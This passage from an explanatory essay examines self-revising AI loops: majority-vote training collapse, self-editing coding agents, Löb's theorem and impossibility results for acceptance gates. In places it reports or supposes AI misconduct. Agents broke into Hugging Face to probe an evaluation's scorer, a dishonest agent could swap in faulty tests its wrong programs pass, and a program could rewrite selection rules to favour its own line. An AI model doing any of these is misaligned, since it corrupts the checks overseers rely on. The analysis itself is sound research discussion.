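The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 competition problems. The model improved on it at the usual rate until between 400 and 600 training steps. Its accuracy then collapsed, while a model trained with the correct answers continued to improve slowly. The reward suddenly rose at the same time, because the 32 solutions now nearly always agreed. After the collapse, the model wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem.

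*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from a smaller model trained on science questions. One question was how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water to make a certain solution, and the other was the top speed of a wheel. The model worked out the correct answer to each (68.4 grams, and a formula for the speed) but then gave 0 as its final answer. It received the full reward because all of its other attempts also ended in 0.

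### Why accuracy rises and then falls

According to a proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), training on the majority answer pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. If the most likely answer to each problem starts with a probability of 40% and each round of training doubles its odds, its probability rises to 57%, 73%, 84% and then 91% over four rounds.

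Suppose also that this answer is right for two thirds of the problems. For the other third, the right answer is the second most likely, with a probability of 35%. The model's accuracy starts at 38%. After four rounds, it is 91% on the first group and 5% on the second. Overall accuracy is then 63%, and it eventually levels off at 67%.

This explains the early gains. But in this example accuracy never falls, because training on one problem doesn't affect the others, and the model never starts giving the same answer to all of them.

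*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) notes that earlier theory treated each problem separately, although the collapse depends strongly on the number of training problems. Its explanation is that training on one problem also shifts the answers to others. If rewarding "0" on one problem makes "0" slightly more likely on all of them, thousands of small shifts in the same direction can outweigh what the model has learned about any single problem. In experiments, removing this shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. In a neural network, however, removing it moved the instability to another shared pattern, and accuracy still suffered.

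The size of the training set also explains why short training on a few problems is safer. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of a single competition, the model soon settled on a single answer for each of nearly all the problems, and accuracy stayed high. Each update depends on how far a solution's reward is above or below the average for that problem. Once all 32 solutions to each problem agree, they all earn a reward of 1, so the differences are zero and the model stops changing.

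Shafayat and colleagues also in effect ran the freezing test by recording the original model's majority answers before training and using them as a fixed answer key. Training became much more stable, and the model did about as well as it had with fresh votes. Some of the recorded answers must have been wrong, so the collapse on DAPO required both wrong answers and an answer key that changed with the model.

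If 2% of the answers in a fixed key are 0, a model that always answers 0 earns 2% of the reward. If the key is instead set by a fresh vote among the model's own answers at every step, the same model earns 100%. An ordinary loop would produce the same useless model if its fixed key had 0 for every problem, so this is not a failure in sense (a). It is a failure in sense (b), because the fixed key guaranteed that giving one answer to every problem would score badly, and voting removed that guarantee.

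The evaluator changed in the sense that the same answer to the same problem scored 0 early in training and 1 later, which cannot happen when the evaluator gives each candidate one fixed score. One could also say that the evaluator never changed, because the rule "reward the most common answer" stayed the same, and that the model exploited this fixed rule. Both descriptions agree on what happened, and recording the votes in advance is a remedy under either.

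### How general is the collapse?

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared majority voting with other rewards that a model can generate from its own output, such as a reward for being confident in each word. With every method, accuracy rose and then fell. The timing of the collapse depended less on engineering choices than on the original model, especially on whether it tended to be right when it was confident. They propose using the number of steps before collapse to predict quickly how much a model will gain from ordinary training with correct answers.

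He and colleagues also found that training on small, specialised sets of problems avoided the collapse, even when the model's initial majority answer to every problem was wrong. Rewards that don't depend on the model's own confidence may also stay useful for longer. In a preliminary experiment with rewards that relied on some answers being easier to check than to find, the model kept improving without collapsing.

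Researchers still disagree about how much a wrong vote matters. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that training on majority votes can proceed much like training on verified answers, and sets out to explain when votes can replace verification. It says that it is still unsettled when training without an answer key works. It also notes that some of the reported gains may have other causes, such as the model having already seen the test problems. The early rise in accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of real learning than it looks, although this does not affect the finding that accuracy later collapses.

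### Evaluators that agents may not touch

Denying an agent permission to change its evaluator does not always keep the agent away from it. During an evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. A high score depends on the evaluator in any loop, so a capable agent may have a reason to investigate or interfere with the evaluator even in an ordinary loop, where it has no permission to change it.

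### When revising the evaluator helps

An evaluator can be wrong from the start, and freezing it then preserves the mistake. If the timetable program stopped counting lunch as an idle hour, its scores would change for a good reason, and it would no longer gain points by scheduling lessons over lunch.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) reports gains from revising the evaluator on purpose. Its evaluators evolve together with the agents they score, but the scoring can change only between periods called epochs. The resulting coding agents outperformed a baseline system on both benchmarks tested. The method also improved the writing of papers and proofs, which no fixed benchmark can score directly.

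The evaluator is fixed within each epoch, so the loop behaves like ordinary search and keeps the guarantees of a fixed score. It can still cycle from one epoch to the next if nothing limits the number of revisions. The evidence is better for programming than for writing, because programming benchmarks have correct answers that the evolving evaluator does not control. Papers have no such answers, so it is harder to tell whether the papers improved or the evaluators began giving higher scores to work of the same quality.

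Repairing faulty tests raises the same difficulty. Suppose 100 programming tasks each have a test, and 10 of the tests are faulty and reject correct solutions. Agent A solves every task correctly. Agent B correctly solves the 90 tasks with sound tests, but on the other 10 it writes wrong programs that the faulty tests accept.

| | Original tests | Revised tests |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90 | 100 |
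| Agent B | 100 | 90 |

If agent A revises the 10 tests, its own score rises by 10 points and its rival's falls by 10. A dishonest agent could produce the same scores by replacing 10 good tests with bad ones that its own programs pass. Nobody can tell from the scores alone whether the tests were repaired or corrupted, even if someone has kept both versions and rerun both agents. But they can tell by checking the tests against the descriptions of the 10 tasks, which specify what a correct program should do. This check remains possible if the loop is allowed to edit the tests but not the task descriptions.

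## What goes wrong when a loop can change its search policy?

When the timetable program changes its search policy to swap only lab lessons, the current timetable keeps its score because the edit moves no lessons. The acceptance gate therefore cannot distinguish good edits of this kind from bad ones. The program can judge the edit only by running the new policy for a while and checking the timetables it finds.

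The result then depends on the length of the trial. Suppose the lab-only policy finds an improving swap every 20 rounds until it has made the 30 improvements that lab lessons allow. The old policy, which can move any lesson, finds an improvement only every 50 rounds but can make 100 in total.

| Rounds | Improvements, labs only | Improvements, any lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | 10 |
| 1,500 | 30 | 30 |
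| 5,000 | 30 | 100 |

The lab-only policy does better in a trial of 500 rounds but much worse over a run of 5,000. Longer trials slow the search. If the program drafts an edit every thousand rounds and tests both policies for 5,000 rounds each time, it spends ten times as long on trials as on its normal search.

An ordinary program given the lab-only policy by an engineer would get stuck at the same point, so the loop isn't behaving in a new way. But the edit removes the guarantee of finding any single swap that improves the timetable. The old policy eventually tries every possible swap, while the new one never tries most of them.

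### A good agent can be a poor parent

The Darwin Gödel Machine, an archive of coding agents that edit their own code, avoids long trials by choosing parents mostly according to their scores on programming tasks. *Darwin Gödel Machine* argues that editing an agent's code is itself a programming task, so a better programmer should also be better at improving itself.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this assumption. They took the family trees from finished runs and compared the measure that each system used to pick parents with the best score among each agent's descendants. The 2026 conference version of *Huxley-Gödel Machine* gives these correlations, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no linear relation:

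| System | Measure of a good parent | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own score | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| SICA, a similar system | Its own score | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Its family's results | 0.778 | 0.626 |

A correlation of 0.285 means an agent's own score accounts for only about 8% of the variation in its best descendant's score. These figures are weighted towards estimates based on more tests. Without the weighting, the new measure's lead over SICA shrinks on SWE-bench (0.512 against 0.444) but grows on Polyglot.

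The new measure pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade. Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests and each of its three children passes 5 of 20. Agent B passes 24 of 60, and each of its three children passes 12 of 20. A scores higher than B individually, 50% against 40%, but A's clade passes 45 of 120 tests, or 37.5%, while B's passes 60 of 120, or 50%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would therefore favour B as a parent.

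The pooled pass rate estimates what Wang, Piękos and colleagues call *clade metaproductivity*, the expected score of the best agent in the family when the run ends. They prove that a loop with the exact value could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. They assume that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use none of the budget and that every self-modification uses one unit of it.

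They then compared the three systems, giving each 800 task evaluations and the same first agent. The first agent solved 24 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks (40%). The best agent from the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34 (56.7%), compared with 32 (53.3%) for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 30 (50%) for SICA. Luck could explain differences this small. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also led on Polyglot, with 30.5% compared with 27.1% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 25.4% for SICA. It used 517 hours of processor time on SWE-bench, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it also ran edits and tests in parallel, so choosing better parents may not account for all of the difference in time.

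Pooling does not help with a new agent, because an agent without descendants has only its own results. The loop still has to let an agent produce children before it can tell whether the agent is a good parent, and it may never do so for an agent with a poor first score.

In ordinary search, too, a candidate's score can be a poor guide to what can come from it. In the earlier example of a local optimum, a timetable that scored 550 was one swap away from one that scored 710. A self-revising loop adds another reason for this mismatch, because the parent also writes the edit, so its children depend on how well it edits as well as on where it starts.

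### Programs that edit their own editor

The shortcut is harder to justify outside programming. Zhang and colleagues point out in *Hyperagents* that an agent that gets better at writing poetry doesn't necessarily get better at changing its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine also has a fixed, handwritten step that turns test logs into instructions for the next edit. One could add a second program to improve that step, but that program would also be fixed and would need a third to improve it, and so on.

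Their answer to this regress is to let the editing code rewrite both itself and the code that does the tasks. The regress argument shows that a stack of fixed levels can never improve its top level, but not that a top level that edits itself will get better, so they tested whether it would by experiment.

On Polyglot, their system improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain comparable to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. They also ran it on paper review and robotics tasks at once. In paper review, a program predicts whether a conference accepted a machine-learning paper. In robotics, it writes the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The programs practised on making the robot walk forward, and the final test was to make it raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median test scores over five runs of 100 rounds.

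| Version | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| First program, before any edits | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Editing code frozen at its first version | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive, so each program replaces the last | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by people for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The first program scored zero at paper review because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the rise to 0.710 came from learning the format. The full system's lead over the customised Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant. These results suggest that a loop can replace human customisation of its search policy, but they do not show that the loop does better.

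Some programs began keeping notes on earlier versions. One note records that an edit to the paper reviewer had over-corrected. The new reviewer accepted 94% of papers and was 52% accurate, down from 61% two generations earlier. The loop could return to the better version only because the archive still held it.

### Who gets to be a parent

In the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed, like the evaluator and the language model. That rule gives each archived program a weight of

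```
weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − top))) × 1 / (1 + children)
```

where *top* is the average of the three best scores so far and *children* is the number of the program's offspring that compiled. A program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its weight. If *top* is 0.5, a program that scores 0.5 and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. A program that scores 0.3 and has no children gets 0.12, so the loop is slightly more likely to pick the weaker one. The formula counts a program's children but ignores how well they did, which is the information that the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses.

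Zhang and colleagues also ran a preliminary trial in which the programs could rewrite this rule. They report that the system can begin to rediscover and adapt known search strategies, but leave open whether such systems can reliably find rules that outperform carefully handcrafted ones.

Making the rule editable also puts at risk the guarantee that every archived program keeps some chance of becoming a parent. The formula ensures this by giving every program a weight above zero. A program that can rewrite the rule could allow only its own descendants to become parents. Its score would stay the same, because the evaluator is fixed, but the loop would stop exploring other lines of descent. The same would happen in an ordinary loop with a badly chosen rule.

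### Did the editor get better?

The version with frozen editing code did much worse than the full system. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) argues that this comparison measures the value of letting the editor adapt, but does not show that a later editor is better than an earlier one. A direct test would run an early and a late editor from the same starting point. Researchers tried this with AIDE², using three runs for each editor, and the result was inconclusive.

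*Hyperagents* includes such a test. Zhang and colleagues took programs that had evolved on paper review and robotics and transferred their editing code and task code, separately and together, to a new task: grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In each case, they kept the editing code fixed for 50 rounds and measured how much the best resulting program improved on its starting point.

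| Editing code | Task code | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| First version | First version | 0.0 |
| First version | Evolved | 0.100 |
| Evolved | First version | 0.620 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.630 |

The first and third rows start from the same task code and differ only in the editor, so the evolved editor was better at producing improvements, at least on this task. But the programs again started from zero because of the output format, which gives a large advantage to an editor that has learned to check formats.

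The advantage was also smaller in longer runs. When the programs could edit their own editors for 200 rounds, those with evolved code reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evolved code sped up the early search, but there is little evidence that it improved the final result.

### Does a failure guide the next edit?

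A good search policy should learn from failures. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, most edits start with a task that the parent failed. A reasoning model reads the log and proposes a general improvement, and a coding agent carries it out. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) asked whether the failure shapes the edit.

The loop picks the failed task that prompts each edit at random from the parent's failures. If that task has no influence on the edit, the new agent should be no more likely to solve it than the parent's other failed tasks. In the public logs, 145 edits allowed this comparison. Twelve repaired the failure that had prompted them, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. If prompting an edit with a failure had raised that failure's chance of repair by 10 percentage points, the test would have detected the effect about 96% of the time.

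The feedback may still have been useful, because the reasoning model was told to propose general improvements, and an edit that removes a cause common to all the failures repairs them all equally. But the result leaves open why the scores rose. In the main SWE-bench run, a typical edit repaired about 7 tasks out of 58 and broke about 6. Rong He simulated the run with edits whose average effect was zero, using the measured spread of effects and the Darwin Gödel Machine's own selection rules. The median best score across the simulated runs was 51%, compared with a best score of 50% in the real run. Selection among undirected edits could therefore explain the rise, though the simulation used figures from the same run and cannot rule out other explanations.

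The logs also suggest why freezing the editor hurts. When agents edited themselves on SWE-bench, the share of attempts that produced a working agent rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second. When the first agent did all the editing, the share fell from 42% to 23%, perhaps because the code it had to edit became less and less like its own. Rong He found no sign that better agents' edits raised the score by more, so self-revision may have helped mainly by producing more working agents.

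Feedback did guide edits in his controlled experiments. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, answered 180 questions by following written instructions. It then received one of its failures with the correct answer and rewrote the instructions. Of 27 working revisions, 14 fixed the answer to the question shown, compared with 7.6 expected by chance. But the average score fell by 19 percentage points. The typical revision fixed about 10 of the 37 failures and broke about 44 of the 143 correct answers. More than half of the broken answers failed on form, for example by running too long, and most of the revisions had rewritten the line that set answer length and format.

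When the instructions contained planted errors, such as a rule to round results to the nearest ten, the same kind of revision raised the score by an average of 5.4 points. In these cases, many failures shared a single cause that the model could edit.

A second experiment prevented the model from changing the format line and tested the revisions on new questions. Qwen3-4B repaired a failure 20 points more often when shown that failure than when shown a similar one. For another small model, Phi-4-mini, the difference was 7 points and not significant. After eight rounds of revision with Qwen3-4B, accuracy on new questions rose by 14.5 points when there was a planted error to remove, but by only 0.4 points when there was none. Thus a search policy can respond to the specific failure it is shown and still barely improve accuracy. Rong He cautions that his experiments did not vary shared causes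 independently of other differences, and that they used small models and a few kinds of task.

### How far the search can reach

A new search policy can change the order in which a loop tries candidates. It can also let the loop reach candidates that the old policy could never have proposed, which affects how far good results on the available data can be trusted on new cases. The theorem by Wang, Dorchen and Jin concerns this second kind of change. It ties a learner's guarantee to a bound on the capacity of everything the learner can reach.

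The *VC dimension* is the usual measure of capacity for rules that answer yes or no. A family of rules has VC dimension *n* if it can label some set of *n* points in all 2^*n* possible ways, but cannot do this for any set of *n* + 1 points.

Their example labels points by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 0 is a constant, so it can label one point plus or minus but always gives two points the same label. The family of constants therefore has VC dimension 1. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line, which changes sign at most once. Straight lines can label two points in all four ways but cannot label three points plus, minus, plus, so their VC dimension is 2.

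A polynomial of degree *d* changes sign at most *d* times. Polynomials of degree *d* can match any labelling of *d* + 1 points, but they cannot alternate between plus and minus over *d* + 2 points, because that takes *d* + 1 changes of sign. Their VC dimension is therefore *d* + 1.

The capacity determines how far a measured error rate may be from the true one. For a family with VC dimension *v*, given *m* examples, the possible gap is about √(*v*/*m*), ignoring constants and logarithms. With 1,000 examples, this is 0.1 for polynomials of degree 9 and 0.32 for degree 99. For degree 999 it is 1, which guarantees nothing, since error rates lie between 0 and 1. If the learner can keep raising the degree, no number of examples is enough for every polynomial it might reach.

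The theorem depends on the capacity of the whole set of predictors that the learner could reach, so limiting the capacity of each version separately is not enough. For example, a family that contains a single rule has VC dimension 0, but a learner that can move freely among all such families can reach every possible rule, so its overall capacity is unlimited.

By contrast, if the learner changes only how it searches a fixed family of rules, the guarantee still holds as long as the learner ends with the rule that best fits the training data. Revising the search policy is therefore safe in this sense if it changes only the order of the search.

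The theorem does not prove that a learner will keep expanding forever. To prove that, Wang, Dorchen and Jin assume that the learner's utility function rewards extra capacity for its own sake. A learner whose utility function rewards only good results might stop expanding early.

A limit on capacity can also be too loose to help. If an agent's code is limited to 10,000 characters of 8 bits each, there are about 2^80,000 possible programs. Labelling *n* points in every possible way takes at least 2^*n* different programs, so the VC dimension is at most about 80,000. The theorem's condition holds, but reducing the possible gap to 0.1 would take around 8 million tasks, and the SWE-bench comparison above used 60. That is the worst-case figure, and a loop that tries only a hundred programs may overfit far less.

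### The Two-Gate rule

Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose an acceptance gate that keeps the guarantee. It accepts a revision only if the revision passes two checks:

- **Validation:** the new predictor's error on a separate set of data is lower than the old one's by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the largest gap expected between measured and true error for any predictor in the permitted family, and τ is the smallest true gain worth having.
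- **Capacity:** every predictor that the revised learner can choose belongs to a permitted family whose VC dimension is below a set limit.

Suppose ε is 0.03, τ is 0.01 and the current predictor has a measured error of 0.20. The gate accepts a new predictor only if its measured error is 0.13 or less. The old predictor's true error is at least 0.17 and the new one's is at most 0.16, so the revision lowers the true error by at least 0.01. Because the bound ε holds for every predictor in the permitted family at once, the loop can use the same validation data for many revisions without the usual selection error.

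The rule also limits the number of revisions. If the true error starts at 0.20 and the best predictor in the family has an error of 0.05, the gate can accept at most 15 revisions that each reduce the true error by 0.01. A self-revising loop needs a fixed score to stop accepting changes, and here that score is the true error.

The gate's drawback is that it rejects many real improvements. In this example, it would reject a predictor with a measured error of 0.15. Halving ε takes about four times as much validation data.

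The guarantee holds only with high probability. Like the theorem, it assumes independent samples from an unchanging source. It also requires validation data separate from the training data, and the designer must fix the permitted family and the thresholds before seeing the validation data. Each version of the learner must pick the predictor that best fits its training data. A coding agent may break some of these assumptions, for instance if its edits change which tasks it gets next.

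### Is this just overfitting?

People who build ordinary learning systems also try many models and keep the one that does best on validation data. This selection can overfit the validation data in the same way, so self-revision may not add a new failure mode here.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin answer that ordinary model selection is a special case of their framework, in which someone fixes the set of candidates in advance. Tuning a learning rate usually leaves the family of predictors unchanged. Tuning the number of layers in a network enlarges the family, but only up to the largest network in the set. A self-modifying system adds risk because it can change the set. A better validation score is then weaker evidence, because nobody has limited the number of alternatives that could have produced it.

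This is a difference in what the designer can guarantee. A fixed program that tries degree 1, then 2, then 3 without end has the same unlimited family, and so does a researcher who keeps adding features until the results look good. Neither has the guarantee. Capping the degree restores it, even if the learner keeps revising itself.

The cap works only if the loop cannot remove it. Wang, Dorchen and Jin say that either the part of the system that enforces the two checks must stay fixed, or every permitted change to it must preserve the limit on capacity. Whatever enforces that second condition needs protection too, and they do not claim to have solved this regress. *Hyperagents* avoids its own regress by letting the top level edit itself, but an editable top level would put the Two-Gate guarantee at risk.

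## Can a loop verify that its own revision is an improvement?

The Two-Gate rule needs a protected part to enforce it, but Schmidhuber's Gödel machine protects little beyond a few variables that the hardware controls, such as the clock. It may even rewrite the code that checks rewrites if it first proves that the change will raise its expected utility.

### What the Gödel machine has to prove

The machine starts with one program that works on its task and another that searches for proofs. The proof searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, the utility function and whatever the designer knows about the environment. It generates possible rewrites and looks for a proof that running one of them now leads to higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and searching further. When it finds such a proof, the machine runs the rewrite.

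Because of this comparison, the machine may pass up a gain to keep searching for a larger one. Suppose a rewrite would bring its expected utility to 700. If it keeps searching, it has a 40% chance of finding a rewrite worth 800 and otherwise ends up with 600. Waiting is then worth 680, so the machine switches to the rewrite it has. If the chance were 60%, waiting would be worth 720, and the machine would keep searching. Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine makes is optimal in this sense, provided its axioms don't lead to a contradiction.

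The search for a proof can take a very long time. The initial searcher tries programs that write proofs, and gives shorter ones a higher probability. In phase *i*, a program with probability *P* runs for up to 2^*i* × *P* steps. Suppose the program that writes the required proof has a probability of 1 in 1,024 and needs a million steps. It first gets enough time in phase 30, by the end of which the search may have used 2 billion steps. This slowdown by a factor of about 2,000 is the same for easy and hard proofs, so Schmidhuber calls the search optimal up to a constant factor, but the factor doubles every time the program's probability halves.

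The machine also ignores any improvement it cannot prove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that every consistent proof system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so the machine may never find some useful rewrites, however long it searches. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, people cannot do much either. But people often adopt a change without proof because it did well in tests.

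### Löb's theorem

According to Schmidhuber, a proof that a rewrite is useful automatically covers all the later rewrites it affects. So if the rewritten machine will also act on proofs, the present machine has to show that acting on them will turn out well. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem makes this difficult.

Let T be a proof system that includes basic arithmetic, and let P be any statement. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P. So T can prove that its own proofs of P are correct only if it can prove P itself.

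The argument uses the self-referential sentence S, "if T proves S, then P is true." Assume that T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", and reason inside T. If T proves S, then T also proves that it proves S, because proofs in T can be checked within T. Together these two results give a proof of P, so by the assumption P is true. Therefore, if T proves S, then P is true, which is S itself. So T proves S. T then also proves that it proves S, and from these two results it proves P.

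Suppose, for example, that a timetable has two clashes. If the system T could prove "if T proves that this timetable has no clashes, then it has none", T would also prove that the timetable has no clashes. But T can prove that there are two, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that its own proofs are always right, even about something as simple as timetable clashes.

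### Trusting a successor

*Tiling Agents*, a short encyclopaedia entry, says that an agent "tiles" if it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same. It raises the question of how the first agent can trust the later ones to keep similar goals. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this question for agents that act only on proofs.

Suppose the timetable program may adopt a timetable only if T proves that it has no clashes, and may hand over to a successor only if T proves that the successor will never adopt a timetable with clashes. If a faster successor follows the same rule, every timetable it adopts will come with a proof in T that it has no clashes. To conclude that these timetables have no clashes, the program needs a proof in T that whatever T proves about clashes is true. By Löb's theorem, T cannot prove this in general. The program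 therefore has to reject a successor that follows the same rule as it does, a problem called the *Löbian obstacle*.

If the program checked every timetable that its successor might adopt, it would have little need for the successor. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares used the name *Vingean reflection*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, for reasoning about a smarter successor without predicting each of its actions.

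The obstacle doesn't block every revision. T can prove that a successor which simply counts clashes will never adopt a timetable with any, because this follows from the counting code. Schmidhuber thinks a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher may also be easy to justify. He may well be right if the machine spends the saved time on its task. But if it spends the time finding more rewrites, it also has to show that acting on the proofs for those rewrites is a good idea, and Löb's theorem may prevent it from doing so.

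### Ways round the obstacle

One remedy is to give each successor a weaker proof system. Let T1 be T with the extra axiom that whatever T proves about clashes is true. A program that uses T1 can trust a successor that uses T. To allow ten generations, the designer starts with ten such layers, and each generation gives one up. The last generation cannot trust a successor like itself, and every generation can prove less than the one before, even though the system is meant to improve itself. Researchers have looked for constructions in which the layers never run out, but an agent that can always trust another successor may put off its task forever (the procrastination paradox, which the next section covers).

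Another approach replaces proof with probability. In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities with arbitrarily small error. They showed that suitable probabilities exist, but did not give a way to compute them.

The simplest remedy is to freeze the rule for accepting proofs and let the loop improve everything else. No version then has to justify the rule, because the designer has already decided to trust T. However, the loop can never move to a better proof system. By the freezing test, the obstacle therefore comes from revising the acceptance gate. This obstacle leaves the loop stuck, which also happens in ordinary search, so it is not a failure in sense (a). It is a failure in sense (b), because the designer can justify a fixed gate from outside, but the loop cannot give the same guarantee for a new gate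 that relies on T.

Some recent work asks when an agent that maximises expected utility would see no advantage in modifying itself. A result from 2025 assumes that the agent knows its later self will choose the best action. An informal note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows for some error in this knowledge and finds that the error carries over to the result without growing. If the error is worth at most 0.02 in expected utility, no self-modification looks more than 0.02 better than staying the same. But even a small apparent advantage could lead the agent to modify itself, so the note does not claim that the agent will tile. For the agent to tile, the error would have to shrink to zero as it learns, for all the self-modifications it could make.

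### A candidate that is good only if the gate rejects it

A gate that accepts only proven improvements rejects some real ones. *The Self-Improvement Problem* examines whether any automatic gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else.

Its first theorem uses a very simple measure of true worth. A program is worth 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it is worth 0. The current program outputs 0, so it is worth 0. The gate can be any program that always finishes with "accept" or "reject". Whatever the gate is, someone can write this candidate:

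```
CANDIDATE:
    if GATE(current program, CANDIDATE) = accept
        then output 0
        else output 1
```

If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0 and is no better than the current program. If the gate rejects it, the candidate outputs 1 and would have been an improvement. The gate is wrong in both cases. The candidate needs access to its own code, and a theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that such a program exists. The proof that the halting problem is undecidable uses the same construction.

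The proof works for many other measures of worth. It requires only that the worth of a program depends on its behaviour, and that one possible behaviour is better than another.

Either half of the guarantee is easy to provide alone, because a gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad change and one that accepts everything never misses a good one. The Gödel machine's gate is a more useful version of the first kind, but *The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that with this measure, any such gate misses infinitely many improvements. To prove that a candidate is better, the gate also has to prove that the current program is worth 0. If the current program runs for ever, the gate has to prove that it never stops, which no sound proof system can do for every such program.

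### Picking one improvement from a list

A loop doesn't need to judge every candidate correctly, as long as it finds an improvement when there is one. The second theorem is therefore about a searcher that receives the current program and the code of a second program that generates a list of proposals. The searcher must return an improvement if the list contains one, and must never return a proposal that isn't an improvement.

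This is also impossible in general. Suppose the first proposal on the list runs the searcher on this same list, then outputs 0 if the searcher picks that proposal and 1 otherwise. All the other proposals are copies of the current program, so they are worth 0.

If the searcher picks the first proposal, that program is worth 0. If it returns nothing, the first proposal outputs 1, and the searcher has missed an improvement. If it picks one of the copies, that program is no better than the current one. The searcher fails even though it can read all the code that produced the list.

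### Random, hidden and changing gates

The candidate above relies on predicting the gate's decision, but making the gate flip coins does not get around the first theorem. Suppose a random gate always finishes and makes the right decision with a probability of at least two thirds for every candidate. An ordinary program could then run the gate on every possible sequence of coin flips and make whichever decision the gate makes more often. For example, if the gate flips two coins and accepts on three of the four outcomes, the program accepts. This program would always be right, which the first theorem rules out, so no such gate can exist.

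Keeping the gate's code secret helps against an opponent who cannot read or run the gate, because that opponent cannot write a candidate that does so. But the bad candidate still exists, so the gate still lacks the guarantee. Secrecy also tends to weaken over time. When one model proposes changes and another reviews them, the proposer may learn to predict the reviewer from its comments or past decisions.

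The theorem also applies to a gate that changes its behaviour as it runs. In each state, such a gate acts as a fixed gate, so there is a candidate it fails on in that state. The theorems cover only fully automatic procedures, so they do not settle whether a gate that consults a person would do better. It might not, because people make mistakes too.

### What a budget restores

All these results assume that candidates may run for any length of time. The third theorem shows that the guarantee holds again if the gate limits how long each candidate may run, how many proposals it considers, and how long it waits for each proposal. The gate then tries every proposal within these limits.

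Suppose each program may run for up to 60 seconds and scores 1 only if it outputs 1 in that time. The gate then returns only improvements by this measure, and it finds one if the whole list arrives on time and contains one.

The self-referring candidate fails here because it would have to run the gate, which runs the candidate for up to 60 seconds and also does other work. The candidate therefore cannot finish within its 60-second limit. It scores 0, and the gate correctly does not pick it.

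However, the gate's decision is correct only by the limited score. With unlimited time, the candidate would compute that the gate had not picked it and output 1, making it a real improvement that the gate did not accept. The limits can vary with the current program and the proposals, as long as the gate can calculate them beforehand, but some behaviour will always lie beyond them. A series of accepted changes can even raise the limited score each time while the true score falls, as a later section explains.

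### What self-reference adds

*The Self-Improvement Problem* acknowledges that its first theorem is close to Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. By this theorem, no program can always decide whether other programs have a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. If the current program is worth 0, a candidate is an improvement exactly when it eventually outputs 1 on input 0. Some programs do this and some don't, so Rice's theorem already rules out a perfect gate.

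A candidate can be hard to judge even if it doesn't refer to the gate. One example is a program that searches for an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors, as the even number 6 equals 1 + 2 + 3, and outputs 1 if it finds one. Whether this program is an improvement depends on whether such a number exists, a question mathematicians have worked on for centuries. A gate could still judge this program correctly by chance, but self-reference makes it possible to construct, for any gate, a specific candidate that the gate is certain to misjudge.

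*The Self-Improvement Problem* presents this construction as the main thing its first theorem adds to Rice's theorem. The addition is smaller than it may seem, because one standard proof of Rice's theorem also uses Kleene's theorem to build a self-referring program. The second theorem adds more, because Rice's theorem is about classifying programs and does not cover finding one good program on a list when the code that generated the list is available.

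Neither theorem requires the loop to revise itself. The gate stays fixed, and anyone could have written the candidates. An ordinary search over programs with a fixed gate faces the same limit, so self-revision does not create this failure. But a self-revising loop may be more exposed to it if its candidates can run the gate or learn from its decisions.

The theorems also do not establish how often real gates fail. They are correct beyond reasonable doubt, since a computer-checkable version of all three accompanies the paper, but they show only that each gate misjudges some candidate, which a loop may never propose. The failures in the experiments with coding and game-playing agents had simpler causes, such as missing log markers and tests that were too easy. Schmidhuber also doubts that Rice's theorem matters much in practice, because it concerns infinite sets of possible inputs, and a real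 machine encounters only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

### Evidence instead of proof

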